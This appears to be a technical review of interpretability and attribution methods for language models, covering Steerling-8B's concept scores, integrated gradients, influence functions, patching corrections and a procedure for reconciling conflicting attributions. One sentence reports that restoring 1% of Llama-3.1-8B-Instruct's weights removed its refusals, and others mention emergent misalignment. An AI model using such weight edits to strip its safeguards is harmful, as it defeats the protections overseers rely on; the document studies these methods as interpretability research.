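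Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because training rewards only prediction and does not push a model to split its activations into meaningful units or to respond sensibly when a word is missing. They trained Steerling-8B to do both. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Because they developed the model, their evaluations of it are not independent.

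### Why the concept scores add up exactly

A language model usually ends with an activation $h$, which it multiplies by a vector $W_y$ to get an output score $\ell_y$ for each possible token $y$. Just before this step, Steerling splits the activation into parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

$K_i$ is the direction of one of 33,732 labelled concepts, and $k_i$ is its activation, between 0 and 1. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the concepts leave out. Multiplying by $W_y$ splits the output score in the same way:

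$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Each term is one concept's score. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to a token.

The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as the difference, so any list of directions, even random ones, would also give an exact sum. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as basically a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before the output step. An SAE fitted to the last layer of an ordinary model would also give an exact sum if its error counted as a term. Steerling differs in its training. The labels existed beforehand, extra losses train the model to activate the right concepts, and randomly dropping the remainder discourages the model from relying on it.

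An exact score still needs careful reading. Suppose that the model is completing "The capital of France is", with these invented scores:

| Source of the score | "Paris" | "London" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European capitals (concept) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| France (concept) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The concept for European capitals contributes most to "Paris" but does not favour it over "London". The last column is also exact and explains that choice better.

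The sum predicts the effect of changing a term only if the other terms stay fixed. If a researcher deletes the France term and leaves the others alone, the score for "Paris" falls by exactly 3. If the remainder is then recalculated, it absorbs the deleted term and the output doesn't change. The sum also doesn't predict the effect of changing an earlier layer, because that change passes through nonlinear computation before it reaches the output.

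### Do the labels fit the concepts?

Guide Labs created the labels automatically. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, and the company clustered the tags into concepts, which the same model named. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. In a blind study of 34 concepts, people saw the words most strongly associated with each concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the most convincing wrong names. These ratings are evidence that the names describe the labelled text well, but the study didn't test what Steerling's own activations represent.

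Madsen and colleagues report that concepts supply 89% of the model's output score after instruction tuning. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, and it is calculated from absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other can inflate it. If labelled concepts contributed 10, unlabelled ones −9 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share would be 95%, even though their net contribution would equal the remainder's.

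The model's error in predicting which labelled concepts a passage contains is 0.002. This doesn't show that the model predicts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If a passage contains about eight, as in a test of the labelling model, giving every concept the same tiny probability would also produce an error of about 0.002. In a third, more informative measure, a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens that its direction promotes most, and rated the match 3.81 out of 5 on average.

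Steering tests whether the directions have the intended effect. Madsen and colleagues added the directions of 72 random concepts to the model's activations, and a language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the resulting text, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.033 to 1.072, although some rarer concepts did not become active at any strength. After further training, partly on responding to steering, the average reached 1.247. The directions can therefore produce their concepts, but this doesn't show that the concepts with the highest scores were necessary for a particular output. Testing that would require deleting them and comparing the effect with deleting random active concepts.

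Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing concepts and copying the activation pattern of a refusal reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. However, copying a refusal could prevent a harmful answer even if the concept scores had misidentified the cause of that answer, just as editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store.

The forum post raises a broader objection, that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. Steerling's concepts do affect its output, because they are terms in the sum. The greater risk is that a concept encodes more than its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A reader would misunderstand that concept's score even though the score would be exact.

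### The mask token as a baseline

Feature attribution needs a way to hide a word without creating an input unlike anything in training. Steerling has one because it is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore tokens replaced by a special mask token. It writes in blocks of 64 positions that all start as masks. During instruction tuning, Madsen and colleagues masked words in the prompts as well as the replies, so that prompts with masked words would remain normal inputs.

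They score words with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. If $T_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $T_{\text{mask}}$ that of the mask, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}})^\top \nabla_{T^{(s)}} \ell_y, \qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}(T_i - T_{\text{mask}})$$

$S$ is the number of steps on the path from the mask to the real word. The model trained only on the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states it trained on. An embedding halfway between the mask and "France" is neither a mask nor a word, so the gradients there may be unreliable.

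If only one token moves at a time, then as the number of steps grows, its score should approach the effect of masking it. One extra run per token would check this. If all the tokens move together, their scores should add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt, but an individual score need not match the effect of masking that token. Madsen and colleagues don't report either check or any other test of the input scores.

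A trained mask also doesn't solve redundancy. The model has learned to guess missing words, so masking "France" may barely change the output if the prompt also mentions the Eiffel Tower.

### Retrieving text that resembles the output

For data attribution, Steerling's final activations are averaged over a passage of output. A small network converts the average into a vector that can be compared with those from a separate embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors. A search then finds the closest of about 11 billion training passages.

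Madsen and colleagues tested the search by looking up 1,000 passages, each by its own stored vector. The passage appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little harm, but it doesn't test the conversion network or the relevance of the results.

The conversion network learned to reproduce the embedding model's vector for the same text. If it did this perfectly, a given sentence would retrieve the same passages whether Steerling, another model or a person had written it. The sentence could also retrieve a passage that was not in Steerling's training data, if someone added that passage to the index.

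Madsen and colleagues say that they measure similarity and do not estimate the causal effect of removing a passage. They consider computing influence functions intractable at this scale. The company's earlier post is less careful and says that model behaviour can be traced to "specific training influences". In one of its examples, the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" retrieves a page about Abraham Lincoln. That page may have helped the model learn the form of such sentences, but the model is unlikely to have learned from it that Obama was the 44th president.

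Similarity search can also miss real causes. In emergent misalignment, for example, a search based on the model's praise for dictators would probably not find the flawed code that caused it. Retrieval is more useful for finding near-copies and possible sources, and retraining could then test their influence.

### The cost in capability

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. They conclude that it has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with compute. Loss fell slightly faster with the module, but they think this is partly because the fixed list of concepts handicaps the smallest models. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. They didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so its effect at that size is an extrapolation.

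Removing the remainder would force the whole prediction through concepts. But doing so in a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 36% to 31%.

Steerling's average benchmark scores are closer to those of older open models before instruction tuning than after it:

| Model | Before instruction tuning (7 tests) | After (6 tests) |
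|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 11% below the other models' average before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. The others used 2 to 16 times as much training compute and different data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of interpretability.

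### Testing the three against one another

Madsen and colleagues show all three attributions side by side for one response, but they don't test whether the attributions agree.

Feature and component attribution can be combined exactly. Integrated gradients can attribute one concept's term, instead of the whole output score, to the input words. Because the terms add up to the output score, a word's scores across the terms add up to its ordinary feature attribution. A table of these scores by word and concept could show whether "France" raises the score of "Paris" through the France concept or through the remainder. The table would add up even if the concept labels were wrong, so testing it would require masking "France" and checking whether the France concept's term falls by the predicted amount.

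Agreement between component and data attribution would be harder to interpret, because both depend on the same embedding model. Its vectors form the retrieval index, and the labelling model used them to assign the concept labels Steerling trained on. Passages with similar vectors therefore tend to have similar labels, so retrieved passages would probably share the output's main concepts even if they hadn't influenced it.

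Retraining would be a stronger test. Pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so repeating only the fine-tuning would be more practical. Researchers could add passages about an invented person to the fine-tuning data, fine-tune the model and record the concept scores for an answer about that person. They could then repeat the fine-tuning twice, once without the passages that rank highest in retrieval and once without an equal number of random passages with matching concept labels. If the model learned the answer from the retrieved passages through the answer's top concepts, removing those passages should lower those concepts' terms more than removing the random ones does. If the answer's score falls mainly through the remainder, the retrieval may have found the right passages while the concept scores failed to capture how they affected the answer.

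Steerling's design would help here because its labelled concepts keep their names after retraining, although their meanings could drift. A newly fitted SAE would have different latents, which researchers would need to match with the old ones. Outside researchers can already try the masking test, but Guide Labs says that the public software doesn't directly support data attribution. The company offers that through a hosted service, which its *Introducing Clarity* (2026) describes as open by invitation.

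### ELIA and explanations added after training

Most models have no built-in concepts, so explanations have to be added later. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. One page shows a heatmap of the words that influenced the output and retrieves training documents similar to the prompt. The search doesn't use the output, so it would return the same documents whether the model answered a question correctly or incorrectly.

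Another page compares the prompt's final activation with average activations for different tasks, such as translation or naming a capital. A third traces a path through the latents of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ablating the traced latents changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. Steerling's concept scores still need this kind of deletion test.

Eidt and Feldhus illustrate the combination with the prompt "The capital of France is". The heatmap highlights "France", the task comparison scores country capitals highly, and the traced latents have labels about countries and geography. This agreement is weak evidence because the subject is obvious from the prompt. The example also leaves out the retrieved training documents.

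ELIA's main addition is a written explanation of each chart, generated by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An automatic checker accepted 628 of the 667 claims (94%) in these explanations. It compares numerical claims with the underlying data, which can catch misread charts. For more general claims, it prompts the same model that wrote the explanation to assess whether they are plausible, although with strict rules and a fixed random seed.

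This can hide a conflict with the data. In one example, according to the explanation, the model moves from basic term recognition to a more nuanced understanding, and the checker accepts this partly because it fits a general principle about layers. Yet the latent for country capitals is in layer 4, while latents for article structures, which are basic grammar, are highly active in layer 21. A reader who saw only the text could easily miss this.

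Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Prior experience did not correlate significantly with the scores, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA lowered the barrier for beginners. But nobody used the charts without the explanations, the sample was small, and the questions may have been easy. Participants found the heatmap the hardest to use and the main circuit graph overwhelming, and they often relied on the facilitator for context. A better test would give some users the charts alone and others an explanation with a planted error, then measure how many of the second group notice the error.

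## A procedure for reconciling conflicting attributions

Retraining is usually the most informative way to settle a conflict between attributions, but it nearly always takes the most computation. The five steps below therefore start with two checks that need little. The third step uses retraining to test influence scores, and the fifth uses it again. A researcher can stop as soon as one step explains the conflict. Published experiments support the individual steps, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

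### Step 1: Check that the attributions share a target

Two attributions that explain different numbers can't contradict each other. This is easy to overlook when one explains a probe's score and the other explains the model's output. Palit and colleagues, whose probe experiments separated encoded from used information, call their method Concept-Targeted Attribution. It traces which internal units raise the probe's score,

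$$S = \theta^\top x_\ell$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x_\ell$ the activation at layer $\ell$. Suppose a harassment report quotes a toxic remark and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". Attributing that word explains the safe continuation, while attributing $S$ explains how the model registered the toxicity.

Across four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the units that contributed only to the predicted word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases and barely changed the probe's score. Ablating the units that contributed only to the probe's score usually left the word unchanged.

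The separation is less complete than it appears from these tests, which exclude the units that both attributions share. For toxicity, ablating the shared units lowered the probe's score by 66 points, compared with 61 for the probe-only units, and changed the word 38% of the time.

If the targets differ, rerunning one attribution with the other's target removes the mismatch. A gradient method needs one more backward pass for this. An influence function needs a new gradient for the target but can reuse stored gradients for the training data. The sign conventions should also match.

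### Step 2: Write down each counterfactual and baseline

One sentence per attribution is enough to state what the method removes, what it replaces it with and what it holds fixed. Writing these sentences takes minutes and can resolve a conflict such as an attention head scoring high under ablation but near zero under patching.

The sentence should also state whether the method removes items singly or in groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing one item at a time misses interactions, but testing every subset of $n$ components would take $2^n$ forward passes. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a joint ranking instead. At each training step, they draw a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-scoring components largely intact, replace most of the others' activations with those from another input, and adjust the scores to preserve the output. On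 a public benchmark for locating components, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A component with a backup may place high in a joint ranking and still score near zero when ablated alone.

For data attribution, the sentence must also state whether the counterfactual concerns one particular training run or the average over new runs. If it concerns the average, no attribution to data can predict the variation between seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out in *MAGIC* (2025).

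An average over training runs can hide differences that affect which example a developer should remove. *f-INE* compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The mean effects are equal, but a developer who will retrain only once is more likely to benefit from removing the first, while one who will keep the best of many runs should remove the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) tries to predict the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, because an example can change that distribution drastically without changing its mean.

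### Step 3: Test each estimate against a direct measurement

Rege advises separating what an attribution is meant to measure from the approximation used to estimate it. Once it is clear which counterfactual each attribution is meant to measure, any remaining conflict may come from an error in one of the approximations.

Component scores can be checked by running activation patching on some of the components. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* for two robot-control models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They altered the instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and compared attribution patching with activation patching layer by layer. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they swapped directions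 in π0.5's instructions, attribution patching gave effects near zero or slightly positive in several layers where activation patching gave strongly negative ones. Leaving out the direction swaps raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the reversed signs do not fully explain the disagreement.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most errors of this kind to curvature in the part of the network after the patched component. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the target $M$ changes by

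$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term. A correction adds the second-order term, which an extra backward pass can compute without building the matrix $H$. Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the target with respect to the activation, while the Hessian in an influence function contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters.

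For example, suppose the target is $a^3$ and patching raises $a$ from 1 to 2, so the true effect is 7. Attribution patching gives 3. The correction adds another 3, which leaves an error of 1. Splitting the patch into two half-steps and correcting each gives 6.75, an error of 0.25. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

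| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on factual completion. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error.

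Zhang and Wang also divide the second term by the first, ignoring signs, to flag unreliable estimates. In GPT-2, this ratio flagged a head that ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. But computing the ratio requires the second term, which takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while activation patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Activation patching is therefore better for checking a short list of suspect components, and the second term is more useful for explaining why an estimate failed.

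A check limited to the highest estimates could have missed the GPT-2 head. For this reason, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use part of their compute to patch a small sample of components from across the whole range of estimates. They add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, then use the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute on the largest estimates alone. The median correction works when most errors on a prompt have the same sign. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of one task. For factual completion, corrections learned from some prompts reduced the error in average effects on others by 75% to 79%.

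### Checking influence scores by retraining

Influence scores warrant more suspicion, and checking them takes far more compute. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with everything else fixed. For a small image classifier, the best existing estimates had a correlation of 0.25 with the resulting losses. For a Gemma-2B model trained on instructions, they did no better than chance. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 on the two models. The older methods are designed to predict an average over random seeds, which may account for part of the gap.

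*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing such a gradient takes about as much compute as training the model, and each target needs a separate gradient. This may be feasible for one disputed prediction from a fine-tuned model. The same gradient predicts the effect of every possible deletion, although the training procedure may need changes to make it smooth enough.

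Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test that is closer to how people use influence scores. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for those items. In the largest models, the share of the top ten that had the right property varied widely:

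| Property | Best influence method |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts | 35% |

Some of the apparent misses may have been real influences. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The facts were also hard to isolate. Deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the models had evidently learned most of these facts, or learned to guess them, from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed.

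In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how redundancy and misleading wording can make an influence ranking unreliable. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50. Adding documents that copied the wording of the test question but described something else reduced recovery to nearly zero.

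This happens partly because the usual loss gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct word. A word predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its gradient, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using log-odds, and averaged only the highest-scoring words in each document so that other words would not dilute the score. With both changes, the share of correct documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

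Comparing an influence ranking with a second method is a poor substitute for retraining, because Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between methods that use different kinds of information. Disagreement between an influence ranking and a text search is therefore normal and doesn't show which one is wrong.

Retraining also needs several seeds, because the scores themselves can depend on chance. In *f-INE*, swapping the order of the first two images of one class was enough to change an image's influence from high to low. If removing the suspected data shifts the target by $d$, and the target varies between seeds with standard deviation $s$, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed with the data, and again without it:

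$$n \approx 16\,(s/d)^2$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the variation between seeds, at the usual 5% significance level, you need about 16 runs of each kind. A shift twice as large needs about four. These runs can take a lot of compute. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take 730 GPU-hours, and the retraining tests in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700.

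### Step 4: Put the scores in a common unit

If both estimates pass their tests and still seem to conflict, a hybrid score can make them comparable. For a conflict that involves a component, its activation $h$ can serve as a shared target. A researcher measures how far a change to the input moves $h$, and uses an influence function to estimate how far a training example moves it, as Concept Influence does for a direction. Multiplying either result by the slope of the output converts it to units of the output:

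$$\text{effect through the component} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\Delta h$$

The input calculation takes a few extra passes, and the data calculation takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function. The data version assumes that the slope would stay the same after retraining, which may be false. For inputs, the product gives a prediction that takes little compute to test. If an input change has an effect of 0.6 through the component, ablating the component should remove that 0.6 and leave the rest.

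### Step 5: Run a crossed intervention

A crossed intervention changes one thing and then repeats the measurement of another. This tests a proposed link between two attributions that neither attribution can establish alone. The version that needs less compute ablates the component and measures the effect of the input again. It takes four forward passes per input, because each of two versions of the input is run with and without the component.

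The expensive version retrains the model without a suspected set of examples $S$ and measures the component's ablation effect $\gamma_k$ again:

$$C = \gamma_k(D) - \gamma_k(D \setminus S)$$

If those examples taught the model to rely on the component, $C$ should be larger than it is after deleting an equal number of random examples. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test by editing Pythia's training data and then ablating an induction head in the edited models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models but compared only their answers, not their components.

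Retraining can move a function to other components, so a change in one neuron does not prove that the model has lost the function. Keeping the original seed and data order reduces this problem. Searching the retrained model for any other component that now performs the function also helps.

For a fine-tuned model, a partial test that takes less compute is to restore the component's weights to their values before fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues restored 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, which removed its refusals while maintaining its capabilities. Such a test can show that fine-tuning acted through particular weights, but not which examples changed them.

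### A hiring classifier

A hypothetical classifier reads job applications and outputs the log-odds of an interview. Words such as "he" and "chairman" get feature scores near zero, but a group of neurons responds strongly to them. An influence function computed for the neurons' activation identifies 200 old applications in the training data.

The researcher first swaps all the gender words in an application at once, so that no remaining word can stand in for another. If the log-odds change, the original word scores were misleading, most likely because the words were redundant. If neither the log-odds nor the neurons' activation changes, the neurons must be responding to something else in this application, as in the earlier loan example.

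Suppose instead that the log-odds stay at 1.2 while the activation rises from 0.6 to 1.8. The neurons register the swap, but the classifier may not use what they encode, or another route through the network may cancel their effect. The slope helps to separate these explanations. If it is zero, the estimated effect through the neurons is zero. If it is 0.5, they add $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$ to the log-odds, so something else must be subtracting 0.6. Setting the neurons to zero tests that prediction:

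| | Neurons active | Neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Gender words swapped | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the swap | 0 | −0.6 |

Both attributions are right in this case. The words have no net effect, and the neurons matter because they offset a penalty that arises elsewhere. A developer who removed these "gender neurons" to make the classifier fairer would expose the applicant to that penalty.

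If all four log-odds were instead 1.2, the classifier probably would not use the neurons for this application, although other components could have compensated for the ablation. If ablation lowered the log-odds equally for both versions, the neurons would contribute something unrelated to the swapped words.

The classifier may treat men and women differently even if swapping the gender words has no effect, because it may respond to names, colleges or career breaks. If ablating the neurons changes the gap between men's and women's average scores across many applications when the swap does not, the neurons probably carry information from such cues.

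The researcher then retrains the classifier several times without the 200 applications, and as many times without 200 random ones. Compared with random deletion, the possible results include these:

| Result of removing the 200 applications | What it implies |
|---|---|
| No neurons respond to gender words, and the swap still has no effect | The applications taught the response, but the classifier didn't need it, or it lost the offsetting penalty too |
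| No neurons respond to gender words, and the swap now lowers the log-odds | The applications taught the offset, and other data taught the penalty |
| The neurons still respond but no longer affect the log-odds | The response came from elsewhere, perhaps pretraining, and the applications taught the classifier to use it |
| No difference from random deletion | The influence ranking is wrong, or other applications teach the same thing |

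In the last case, changing the interview decisions recorded for the 200 applications may be more informative than deleting more of them. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting influential examples had a strong effect even when deleting them did not.

### Conflict patterns and next tests

| Conflict | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a concept, but attribution of the output does not | Different targets; the output doesn't use the concept | Attribute both targets, then ablate the components found by only one |
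| A component scores high under ablation and near zero under patching | Different replacement activations | Repeat both with the same replacement |
| An input has no effect, but components respond to it | Unused information; routes that cancel; redundant inputs | Change all related inputs at once, with and without the components |
| Attribution patching and activation patching differ in size or sign | Curvature later in the network | Trust activation patching; check a sample of the other estimates |
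| The highlighted words are missing from the influential training examples | The examples share a pattern, not a word | Score parts of the training examples, then edit the pattern in the test input |
| A text search finds documents that state a fact, but an influence ranking does not | Redundant documents; diluted scores; indirect evidence | Recompute with log-odds, then retrain without each group |
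| Influence rankings differ between training runs | Dependence on the seed or data order | Average over seeds, or fix the seed if the question concerns one model |
| Deleting influential examples changes nothing | Redundant data; too few runs; a poor estimate | Delete a larger group or rewrite the examples, with random controls |
| Retraining removes a behaviour, but the component remains | The component formed earlier or has another use | Ablate it in the retrained model |
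| Retraining removes a component's response, but the behaviour remains | The function moved; the behaviour never needed the component | Search the retrained model for the function, then ablate what turns up |
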